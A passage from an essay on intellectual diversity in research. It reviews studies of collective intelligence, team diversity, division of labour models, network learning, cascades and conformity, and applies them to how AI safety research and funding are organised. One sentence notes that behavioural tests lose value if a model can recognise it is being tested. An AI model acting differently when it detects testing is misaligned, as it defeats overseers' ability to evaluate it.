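Researchers outside the original group have had mixed results. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues review several of the critiques in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025). Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six studies and concluded that the factor explained only limited variance in group performance. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis did not find a dominant factor in groups that communicated by text. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' own intelligence explained much of the difference in performance between groups, while social perceptiveness, equal turn-taking and the share of women were not significantly related to performance.

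In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) tested 85 university students in 29 groups. A two-factor model fitted their data better than a one-factor model, and the share of women had no effect. They also criticise Riedl and colleagues for pooling only their own studies, about half of them unpublished, and leaving out published work by others that mostly reached different conclusions.

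That criticism is a good reason not to treat the 22 studies as a summary of the field. But Rowe and colleagues' sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect of gender. If the true correlation between the share of women and collective intelligence were 0.2, fewer than one in five studies of 29 groups would detect it.

The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Blanchard and colleagues gave pairs of people well-structured problems, each with a single correct answer. Individual intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pairs' performance, higher than the 0.15 in the 2010 study. One likely reason is that their individuals and pairs took versions of the same reasoning test, while the 2010 groups also had to brainstorm and negotiate.

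Socially sensitive pairs did better in this study too, although Blanchard and colleagues measured sensitivity with a different test because of doubts about Reading the Mind in the Eyes. Pairs with more women were more socially sensitive, which raised their expected score. But when the researchers controlled for social sensitivity and other factors, all-female pairs scored about half a standard deviation below all-male pairs, while mixed pairs did not differ significantly from all-male ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the tasks relied on kinds of reasoning in which men tend to have a small advantage. The two effects partly cancelled out, and the overall relationship between the share of women and performance was not statistically significant.

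The effect of a group's gender composition therefore probably depends on its task. Much research has no known correct answer and takes more than two people, so it may be closer to the tasks in the 2010 study. But groups that spent an afternoon brainstorming and planning shopping are weak evidence about specialists who work together for months.

*The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) revises the account of the factor given in the 2021 meta-analysis, which two of the three co-wrote. It reanalyses data from 22 studies with the same total of 1,356 groups. The best model had three related components, which the researchers identify as collective memory, attention and reasoning. It had a particular advantage in established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together. This brings the researchers closer to critics who had argued that one factor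 was too simple, but it does not answer the objection that they pooled only their own studies.

### Expecting others to think differently

Demographic diversity might also improve a group's thinking even when its members think alike. People who notice that their colleagues come from different backgrounds may expect disagreement and prepare for it. They may also feel less pressure to get along. Peters reviews experiments on these effects, many by the psychologist Katherine Phillips and her colleagues.

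In one study of mock juries, white jurors in racially mixed groups raised more new facts about the case and made fewer errors than white jurors in all-white groups. Since the comparison was between white jurors, the improvement did not come only from what black jurors contributed. In another experiment, people prepared less thoroughly for a meeting when they expected the other members to be like them.

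Even a trivial difference between teammates can affect how a group responds to disagreement. Phillips and a colleague told students that they would work in teams of three to choose a company for another firm to buy. Some heard that both teammates lived on their side of campus, and others that only one did. Living on the same side led many students to expect similar opinions about the purchase, though where they lived had nothing to do with the task. When a member of the majority disagreed, students in the uniform groups felt more negative about the disagreement and engaged less with the task than those in the mixed groups.

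Sheen Levine and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated markets. Traders knew whether their market was ethnically mixed, but not who had made each bid or offer. Prices fitted the assets' true values 58% better in the mixed markets than in the uniform ones, where traders were more willing to accept speculative prices and even skilled traders made pricing errors.

Levine and colleagues think that traders in uniform markets placed too much trust in each other's decisions. Peters replies that the study did not measure trust. Traders in mixed markets might instead have expected tougher competition, or assumed that the others knew something they didn't. Any of these would make traders check prices more carefully, but their implications for a research team differ. Greater distrust, for example, might help a team find errors in a proof but also make members reluctant to share unfinished work.

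Noticing differences can also do harm. According to Peters, the danger is greatest when people compete, feel that their group is under threat, or belong to a team that several differences divide along the same line. A team might split in this way if all its engineers were men and all its policy researchers were women. Members may then favour their own side and overlook what the others can contribute.

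Peters describes studies by van Dijk and colleagues of 97 diverse teams, in which people expected women to do better on emotional tasks and men on mathematical ones. When these expectations were wrong, discussing information more thoroughly could make a team perform worse, because the people with the most influence were not the most competent.

Scientists often work under the conditions that Peters considers dangerous. They compete for funding and recognition, and many have prejudices about other disciplines. In a survey of 449 earth scientists, for example, respondents rated social scientists as significantly less competent than natural scientists.

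Peters therefore suggests that organisers of some new scientific teams should tell members that they differ in ways they can't see, such as religion, politics or sexual orientation, without saying who belongs to which group. Members would then expect disagreement but have less opportunity to take sides. The traders in Levine and colleagues' mixed markets were in roughly this position. Peters acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the idea on such teams.

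It would also be hard to do. Colleagues who work together for months learn a lot about each other, and they usually notice gender at once. Peters replies that scientists increasingly collaborate online without having met, and that people cannot always recognise even gender or ethnicity.

The experiment with the two sides of the campus raises another problem with using this research to argue for demographic diversity. If such a trivial difference makes people think harder, an organiser might get the same benefit by warning an existing team to expect disagreement. The experiments don't show that recruiting people from other backgrounds is the best way to get it.

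It is also unclear how much these effects matter in ordinary work. If noticing diversity usually improved performance as much as it did in the simulated markets, the average correlation at work would probably be much larger than 0.014. The effect might fade as colleagues get to know each other, but Wallrich and colleagues found no sign that the link between demographic diversity and performance depended on how long a team had existed. Perhaps division within teams offsets the benefit, or the benefit occurs mainly among strangers in laboratories.

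### Mixed teams in science

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, examined 6.6 million papers published in the medical sciences since 2000. On average, papers by teams of men and women were more novel and had more impact than papers by all-male or all-female teams of the same size. The advantage was greater in more evenly balanced teams. This result favours a mix of men and women, unlike the finding that groups do better the more women they have.

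These results seem more encouraging than those of the meta-analysis of workplace teams, which measures something different. Wallrich and colleagues estimate the share of the variation in performance that diversity accounts for. In a sample of millions of papers, a difference between mixed and same-gender teams can be highly statistically significant and still account for very little of the variation between papers.

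A comparison of this kind also cannot show that mixing men and women caused the difference. Scientists choose their collaborators, and the choice may depend on the project. A large, well-funded laboratory may attract both more women and better ideas. A project that combines several specialties may be more likely to produce novel work and, because the gender balance differs between specialties, more likely to include both men and women. In that case the benefit would come from the range of expertise.

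Yang and colleagues addressed part of this problem by comparing papers by the same researchers. If a scientist's mixed-gender papers do better than her other papers, her talent can't explain the difference, as long as it stays the same over time. But she may have chosen different colleagues for her more ambitious projects, or joined mixed teams later in her career, when she had more experience and money.

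Published papers also give an incomplete picture of how teams perform, because teams that quarrel and give up usually publish nothing. If mixed teams broke up more often than uniform ones, those that did publish might be unusually good, making mixed teams look better than they are. The bias would favour uniform teams if they were the ones that broke up more often. A funder or fellowship could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning willing researchers to teams and following every team, including those that never finish.

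## Variety of approaches across a research field

Everyone in a team can think alike without harming the field, provided that other teams think differently. Suppose ten laboratories study why a language model gives false answers about medicines. If each laboratory specialises in a different method, the field tries ten approaches. If each instead employs the same mix of programmer, pharmacist, linguist and psychologist, every team is varied, but all ten may run much the same study. Evidence about how single teams perform is therefore not enough to determine how varied a whole field should be.

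### Dividing labour between methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a "very important molecule". They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that an individual has a better chance with X-rays, so every chemist, being rational, uses X-rays, and the community still hasn't solved the problem.

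The chemists' mistake is to ignore diminishing returns. One of Kitcher's formulas for the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p(n) = P(1 − e^(−kn))

P is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly its chance of success rises as workers are added. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the field's chance of success is the sum of their individual chances.

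Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.1 for both methods, and P is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models.

| Chemists taking X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 51.9% |
| 19 | 1 | 53.9% |
| 15 | 5 | 58.4% |
| 13 | 7 | 58.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 56.9% |
| 0 | 20 | 25.9% |

The twentieth chemist to take X-rays adds less than one percentage point to the field's chance of success, while the first to build models adds almost three. The field does best when seven chemists build models, even though all of them consider that method inferior.

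Under Kitcher's formula, splitting N workers between two methods is better only when ln(P₁/P₂) is less than kN. A field should therefore divide its labour if it has many workers, if its methods respond quickly to effort, or if the methods have similar prospects. In this example, a group of seven or fewer should all take X-rays.

Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If each method needed eight chemists to reach its full potential, 20 chemists could staff both. If each needed all 20, splitting the group would waste effort, and everyone should use the better method.

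Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than if they had given up, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable. However, the example relies on hindsight, and most theories that a stubborn minority defends are never accepted.

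No central authority assigns scientists to methods, so Kitcher asks whether "baser motives" could divide them well. A chemist who wants the credit for solving the problem first may prefer the less crowded method. However, this may not produce the best split. On a web page about his research, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that models of this kind by Kitcher and Michael Strevens behaved quite differently after he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two assumptions. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best way to search.

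### How a well-connected field can settle too early

Unlike Kitcher's chemists, real researchers have to find out how promising each method is, and what they learn depends on which methods they try. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) illustrates this problem with four medical researchers who must choose between an established treatment and a new one. The new treatment is better, but the researchers don't know that, and each starts with a different estimate of the probability that it is.

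| Researcher | First estimate | Estimate after hearing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Only C and D think the new treatment is probably better, so only they try it. Each has a 40% chance of a disappointing result, and by bad luck both get one. The chance would have been 60% if the new treatment were worse. Everyone who hears both results therefore multiplies their odds that the new treatment is better by (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9.

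All four estimates are now below 0.5, so everyone uses the established treatment. Its success rate is already known, and using it reveals nothing about the new one, so the group will never discover its mistake. If D had not heard about C's result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another experiment, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman's computer simulations repeat this process many times, using a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had developed:

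1. Each researcher starts with a random estimate of the probability that the new method is better.
2. Each uses whichever method seems better. In the standard version, a researcher makes 1,000 attempts per round, and the old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%.
3. Each sees their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and updates their estimate by Bayes' rule.
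4. The process stops when everyone has abandoned the new method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

Zollman compared several networks. In a cycle, researchers sit in a ring and see only the results of the two people beside them. In a complete network, every researcher sees everyone's results. With ten researchers, the group settles on the better method in about 89% of runs in the complete network and about 97% in the cycle.

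A run of bad luck with a new method discourages everyone at once in a complete network, where everyone sees all the results, but only a few people in a cycle, where each person shares results with just two neighbours. The others in the cycle keep testing the method and can later persuade their neighbours to return to it. When Zollman compared a complete network of six people with the most reliable network of that size, four times as many people in the complete network as in the other changed methods after disappointing results from the new one.

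The cycle is much slower, however, because favorable results also spread slowly. It is more accurate only when the new method really is better. If the new method is worse, researchers in any network eventually abandon it, but those in a sparse network take longer.

### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman had claimed that sparser networks were more reliable however large the difference between the methods. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested a much wider range of conditions and found that this advantage often disappeared. With ten researchers making 1,000 attempts per round, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method's success rate was raised from 50.1% to 51%. At 52.5% there was no advantage, because the better method was so easy to recognise that nearly every group found it.

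Larger groups also gained little from sparse communication, because they collected so much evidence. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs, and the cycle found it in every run. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Less communication therefore helps only when the problem is hard, which in this model means few researchers, small samples and methods of nearly equal quality. Rosenstock and colleagues note that this remedy is odd because it gives researchers less evidence when evidence is already scarce. They suggest that a field could instead demand more data before accepting or rejecting a theory, or rely on some researchers to be stubborn or to keep trying both methods. These alternatives also prevent premature agreement while letting everyone see all the results.

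In all these models, a field needs its members to disagree for a while but eventually settle on an answer. According to Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, either limited information or extreme initial beliefs can maintain a variety of approaches, but the two together maintain it indefinitely, so the group never reaches agreement. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that whatever maintains variety can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

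Experiments with people give these models some support. Zollman (2025) reviews the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks* and cites several experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better with less information about each other's attempts. He also points out that exploration is a public good, because the person who tries an unpromising method bears the burden and everyone else can use the result. Self-interested people will therefore probably explore too little.

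### Distrust and conformity between social groups

Hong and Page's model and Zollman's model do not assign a gender or nationality to their simulated agents. In *Diversity, Trust and Conformity* (2022), Fazelpour and Steel added social groups to Zollman's model to see whether demographic diversity could help even if the groups did not differ in knowledge or methods.

In their first simulation, each researcher gives full weight to evidence from their own group and a weight of w to evidence from the other, where a w of 1 means full trust and lower values mean more distrust. In complete networks, groups with extreme distrust (a w of 0.005) did worst, and groups with full trust came second to last. Moderate distrust gave the best results. It had much the same effect as sparser communication, because a misleading result from one group did not immediately persuade the other.

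The benefit was greatest when the two groups were of similar size. In sparse networks, where bad news already travelled slowly, distrust made little difference until it became strong enough to do serious harm.

The second simulation concerns conformity. Researchers now care about fitting in with their own group as well as about success, and the attraction of method A is

(1 − κ) × (estimated success rate of A) + κ × (own-group members using A) / (everyone in the network)

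The number κ measures how much they care about fitting in. People from the other group count in the denominator but exert no pressure, so their presence dilutes the pressure.

For example, suppose that κ is 0.02 and that one researcher in a network of ten uses method B and believes its success rate is one percentage point higher than A's. In a uniform group, the other nine use A. The difference in social reward is 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.016, which outweighs the expected gain of 0.98 × 0.01, or 0.0098, so the researcher switches to A. If only five people belong to the researcher's group and the other four use A, the difference is 0.02 × (0.4 − 0.1), or 0.006. This is less than the expected gain, so the researcher keeps using B, and everyone can learn from the results.

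Mixed groups did better than uniform ones when κ was small, even with only one outsider among ten members. When κ was larger, mixed groups did worse, because the two subgroups within them often settled on different methods and kept using them.

The conformity simulation uses a fairly easy problem, in which the better method succeeds 51% of the time, to match experiments on conformity. The distrust simulation uses Zollman's hard problem, in which the rate is 50.1%, so distrust would probably help less if the better method were easier to recognise. Fazelpour and Steel reply that nobody should expect variety to help when the answer is obvious, and cite van Dijk and colleagues' finding that cognitive diversity is most useful in complex tasks. They also warn managers not to stir up distrust between employees. The model omits differences in power, and members of a distrusted minority might leave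 a real organisation.

### How AI safety research is spread

The alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey generally doubted that existing research agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They also doubted that current work would solve alignment before someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Yet they considered evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and interpretability the most promising kinds of research. They were less enthusiastic about getting AI systems to solve alignment, and least enthusiastic about theory. They predicted each other's preferences accurately.

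These answers are consistent, because researchers, like Kitcher's chemists, can prefer the method with the best prospects and still wish that someone would try the others. AE Studio suspects that evaluations and interpretability attract people partly because progress in them is tangible, measurable and prestigious.

AE Studio concluded that the field should pursue more neglected approaches. It has an interest in that conclusion, since it works on such approaches and expects that most people would class them as theory. Pessimism about current research is not by itself a reason to spread researchers across more approaches. In Kitcher's formula, halving the prospects of both methods doesn't change the best split of researchers between them, because only the ratio of the prospects matters. The doubts about coverage are better evidence, since they suggest that researchers know of worthwhile approaches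 that few people are trying. However, the sample was small and self-selected, and researchers' views may have changed since.

The informal count of the field from September 2025 lists about 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety. Its entries add up to about 120 in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and only 13, or about 2% of the total, in agent foundations and other theory. The count also includes ten people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who worked on agent foundations until 2024, compared with eight at the three groups that still work on it.

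These figures are rough because the count puts each organisation in a single category. For instance, it treats all 40 safety researchers it attributes to Anthropic as working on interpretability. About a third of the field also falls under "miscellaneous". The pattern matches the preferences in AE Studio's survey, but it doesn't show whether too few people work on theory, since 2% could be enough if theory has much worse prospects than other approaches.

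Funding is harder to trace because AI companies pay for much of the research and do not publish their spending by research agenda. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals in technical AI safety offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. A funder that lists many areas is open to variety, but most of its money may still go to the popular ones.

### The case for concentrating when time is short

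People who expect very powerful AI within a few years have a reason to concentrate on what already works. Kitcher's formula has no deadline, but assuming that k is proportional to the time available adds one. If the 20 chemists had only a third as long, kN would fall from 2 to 0.67, just below ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69, and all 20 should then take X-rays.

A new approach may need shared tools, trained staff and several years of failed attempts before it produces anything useful. A small field could end up with many research agendas that are all too small to succeed.

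This argument depends on when powerful AI will arrive, which nobody knows. In early 2024, most alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey did not expect AGI within five years, though they thought their colleagues did. Given this uncertainty, the field has reason to put most people on methods that could help soon and some on slower ones.

Concentrating research on a few methods is also riskier if those methods share a weakness. Behavioural tests, for example, all become less informative if a model can recognise that it is being tested. Kitcher's assumption that only one method can succeed does not fit this situation well, because a developer can simultaneously test a model, inspect its internal workings and restrict what it can do. A second method is then most valuable if it catches what the first misses, even if it is weaker on its own.

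The network models give less guidance. Like their hard cases, AI safety is a small field whose methods are difficult to compare. But in Zollman's model, anyone who uses the better method for long enough will learn that it is better. Alignment researchers can't yet test whether a method would work on systems far more capable than today's, so they might not learn which agenda was right even after a long period of disagreement.

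### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety is closely related to AI ethics, whose researchers study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Both groups want to prevent harm from AI, but they seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within one of the two groups, and about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them.

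The 80% is less striking if one community is much larger than the other. If people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would be within a community when the two were equally large, and 68% when one was four times the size of the other. Some separation is also normal because researchers tend to write with people in their own specialty. The concentration of links in so few papers is more worrying, because much of the contact between the communities could end if a few people changed jobs.

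In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe how AI safety developed its own way of producing knowledge. They argue that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk are fundamental to the field. In their account, the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce each other, and its members carry its assumptions into companies, universities and government. A newcomer could learn about the field, find a job and have their work judged without leaving this community.

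Many ethics researchers think that concern about future catastrophes draws attention away from harms that are already happening. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this criticism of an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to focus on what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and concentrating power. Safety researchers reply that a catastrophe could be irreversible and far larger than present harms, so people must prepare before there is direct evidence of it.

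In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim about distraction. In survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence about short-term public opinion, but it does not show whether the two fields compete for limited grants, jobs or legislators' time.

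Some separation may be useful, since it lets people with different assumptions work without first persuading each other. Fazelpour and Steel's simulation may not be good evidence for this, because its two groups are trying to answer the same question. Safety and ethics researchers often ask different questions, partly because they disagree about which harms matter most, and more data will not settle that disagreement.

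AI ethics researchers test models for discriminatory answers and safety researchers test them for dangerous abilities, so both need to know whether their tests measure what they are supposed to. If they don't read each other's work, each may repeat mistakes the other has already corrected. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI safety for everyone*, argue that presenting AI safety mainly as preventing existential catastrophe can exclude researchers who work on the safety of existing systems.

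### New ideas that few people take up

A field can also waste variety when its members publish unusual ideas that nobody uses. In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, Hofstra and colleagues (2020) studied about 1.2 million doctoral dissertations, nearly all of those written in the United States from 1977 to 2015. They used text analysis to find the dissertations that were the first to link two concepts, then counted how many later dissertations used each link.

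Scholars from groups under-represented in their discipline, by gender or race, introduced more new links on average, but other scholars took up those links less often. Even when their contributions were as influential as those of the majority, under-represented scholars were less likely to go on to successful academic careers.

This is better evidence for the proxy argument than most studies of teams provide, because it measures something close to the ideas themselves. But new links are not necessarily good ones. Hofstra and colleagues found that women's new links tended to join more distant concepts, and that other researchers took up such links less often. Some of the gap may therefore exist because unusual combinations are harder to use, rather than because readers discount the people who propose them. In either case, a field gains little from recruiting people with new ideas if their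 colleagues ignore those ideas.

AI tools may be narrowing the range of ideas. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less.

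As in Kitcher's story, what is best for each scientist may not be best for the field. AI tools work best where there is already plenty of data, so scientists who use them have a reason to move towards established topics. But the comparison is observational, so scientists who adopt AI may already have been more productive or more interested in popular subjects. Most of the papers predate today's language models, which could narrow research further or make unfamiliar topics easier to enter.

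## Conformity and deference in research communities

Researchers can also become more alike after they join a field, if they adopt their colleagues' views or stop mentioning their own. Conformity means moving one's stated or actual view towards the group's because the group holds it. Deference means adopting another person's judgement because one thinks that person is better placed to judge.

Suppose a newcomer to AI safety doubts that interpretability will be much use, while her colleagues seem enthusiastic about it. She may change her mind because she assumes that so many able people must have good reasons. Or she may keep quiet because she wants them to like her, believes that nobody shares her doubts when many do, or worries that a known sceptic won't get the next grant. An anonymous questionnaire would reveal doubts that she is hiding, but not doubts that she has abandoned.

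### Learning from other people's choices

Zollman's simulated researchers see each other's results, but real researchers often see only which agenda a colleague has joined, not why. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this can lead a group of perfectly rational people to the wrong choice.

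Suppose researchers choose one at a time between two agendas, one of which is better. Each has private evidence that points to the better agenda 70% of the time. Each also sees the earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who finds the total evidence balanced follows their own private evidence.

The first researcher chooses an agenda based only on her own evidence. If the second researcher's evidence agrees with her choice, he picks the same agenda. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced, so he follows his own and picks the other agenda.

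| First two choices | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Everyone picks the better agenda |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Everyone picks the worse agenda |
| One of each | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | The next two start afresh |

When the first two agree, the third researcher should copy them even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth knows that she would have copied them in any case, so her choice tells him nothing, and he should copy them too. The same is true of everyone who follows. Economists call this an information cascade. Since a split only postpones the outcome, the chance that the group settles on the worse agenda is

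0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 0.155

The group locks into the wrong answer about 15.5% of the time, however many people join. Lock-in usually happens early, since ten people have only a 1.3% chance of choosing without starting a cascade.

Copying still makes sense for each researcher, who would be wrong 30% of the time alone. But the group wastes nearly all its evidence. If 21 researchers voted according to their own evidence, the majority would be wrong only 2.6% of the time. If an outsider saw 20 researchers in a row choose the same agenda and mistook their choices for independent judgements, they would put the odds that the researchers were right at about 23 million to 1. The true odds are about 5.4 to 1.

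Cascades are fragile, however. Suppose the third researcher joins the popular agenda but publishes her contrary evidence. If the fourth also has contrary evidence, he sees that the evidence is balanced overall and follows his own. A researcher who shares her doubts therefore helps her colleagues even if she joins the popular agenda.

In experiments, people copy less than this model predicts. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 of them in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) and found that the average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1. This stubbornness cost participants money but gave later participants more information. People choosing a research agenda in an unfamiliar field may trust their own judgement less than these participants did.

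### Wanting approval

Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments are the best-known evidence that people go along with a group they can see is wrong. A student sat with several others and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the student spoke. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch reported that 123 students gave the majority's wrong answer on 36.8% of those rounds. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the majority.

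Some of the students who went along with the majority told Asch they had assumed the others were right, and some said they hadn't wanted to spoil his results. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the wish for approval from other reasons for conforming. But when one other person in the room gave correct answers, students went along with the majority only about a quarter as often.

Later experiments have had very different results. In 1980, Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer repeated the procedure with British students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry, who conformed once in 396 trials. Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled 133 studies from 17 countries in 1996 and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. But in *The power of social influence* (2023), Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 Swiss students and found an error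 rate of 33%, close to Asch's. The rate fell to 25% when students were paid for correct answers. Students conformed 38% of the time on questions about their political opinions.

Research questions are more like the political questions than Asch's line comparisons, since a dissenter can't check the answer by looking. Researchers also have to go on working with the people they contradict, whereas Asch's students could leave after an hour. Both differences suggest that the pressure to conform could be stronger in a research community. But scientists can win praise for showing that their colleagues are wrong, and Asch offered no such reward.

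### Misjudging what others think

People can also conform to an opinion that hardly anyone holds, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In a 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, Princeton students believed that the average student was more comfortable with campus drinking habits than they were. If each student keeps quiet because of that belief, nobody finds out that it is mistaken.

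AE Studio looked for such mistakes in early 2024 by asking people for their own views and then for their community's views. On a five-point scale of how promising a cause is, EAs predicted that the community would rate AI and existential risk at 4.43 on average, but the actual mean among respondents was 3.84. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, while they predicted that over 40% would. They also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much other EAs valued high intelligence compared with qualities such as a strong work ethic.

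The alignment researchers also misjudged their colleagues' views. They expected colleagues to see safety research as incompatible with work that makes AI more capable, but most did not. They were also more hopeful about significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives than they thought their colleagues were. A researcher who wrongly believed that everyone else had given up hope might well hide her own optimism.

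However, the predictions may have been accurate and this self-selected sample unusual. The predictions also covered the technical alignment researchers whom the sample left out, but their absence alone can't explain the gap. Even if all those researchers had given AI risk the top rating, they would have to make up half the community to raise the mean from 3.84 to 4.43.

In the comments on AE Studio's post, a member of the team behind the Effective Altruism Survey disputed the finding. That survey included more than 500 people who worked for EA organisations, and they gave AI risk and biosecurity higher priority than global poverty or animal welfare. AE Studio replied that its respondents had rated how promising each cause was, while those in the larger survey had said how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. It conceded that its respondents' predictions resembled the larger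 survey's results. The respondents may have judged the community correctly, in which case AE Studio mostly found that its own sample differed from the community. AE Studio's survey is also more than two years old.

### Depending on funders and employers

The causes that received the most money matched AE Studio respondents' predictions of the community's views more closely than they matched the respondents' own ratings. EAs may be inferring what the community thinks from what its funders pay for. They also have a more direct reason to care what funders think.

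One foundation, Coefficient Giving, supplies much of the philanthropic money for AI safety. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's grantmakers from mid-2026, estimates that it gave $400 million in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. That is nearly three quarters of the listed funders' total for 2025 and a little over half for 2026, as other large donors expand. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The list leaves out governments and the AI companies' own research budgets. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field on LessWrong, claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that a record 24 new organisations started in 2024.

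Organisations vary in how much they depend on a single funder. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a blog post based on tax filings, the non-profit Redwood Research had revenue of only $22,060 and expenses of $2.9 million in 2024. It had received about $25 million from Coefficient Giving over the years. The filing doesn't explain the fall in revenue, which may only reflect the timing of grants. By contrast, FAR.AI, another non-profit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had commitments from several large funders, so it could probably survive losing one.

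Employers can more directly restrict what researchers say. In late 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quoted a former OpenAI employee, who said that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication. The employee said these reviewers commented mostly on how a paper would look rather than whether it was right, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be approved. A former researcher there also said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its harms. This testimony is anonymous and concerns one company, but the practices it describes could make researchers' published views more uniform than their private ones.

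Transformer also describes a community in which funders, researchers and company staff are often friends, housemates or partners, so someone who disagrees at work can lose friends as well as a grant. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers, and called the surge "misguided". Yet in the week Transformer's article appeared, Google DeepMind announced that it was scaling back some of its work in that area, so the field's enthusiasm had not kept everyone committed to it.

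Dependence on a funder shows that pressure is possible, not that anyone applies it. Transformer published this criticism even though it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. But a funder can have an effect without punishing anyone. Applicants who guess that a critical proposal will fail won't submit it, and the funder may never know that they considered it.

### Criticism from inside effective altruism

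In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, then a member of the movement, argued that it valued agreement too much. EA organisations often said they wanted "value-aligned" people without defining the term. Cremer accepted that like-minded colleagues work together efficiently because they don't have to debate first principles. But she argued that EAs had not yet established what doing good consists of, so they needed people who would question their assumptions.

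Cremer thought that EAs' admiration for intelligence made such questions harder to ask. If someone objects to a revered leader's decision, others may conclude that the person didn't understand it. She also cited surveys in which 81% of EAs (in 2019) and 23% of professional philosophers favoured consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of actions matter morally. This shows uniformity, but a movement that compares charities by their results would attract consequentialists even if nobody changed their views after joining.

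In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might increase harm. When the paper was published, Cremer wrote that the pair had lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of it. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, and it had gone through 28 versions. Many reviewers were helpful, but others tried to stop its publication. Senior scholars privately told the pair that they could lose their funding if they criticised the movement's central figures.

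This account gives only one side, and some reviewers may have thought the paper was bad. Cremer said she and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. But unfounded fears can silence people too, and several EAs told them that they agreed with the paper but did not want their names connected with it. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that he was sorry about their experience and would like to see such critical work funded.

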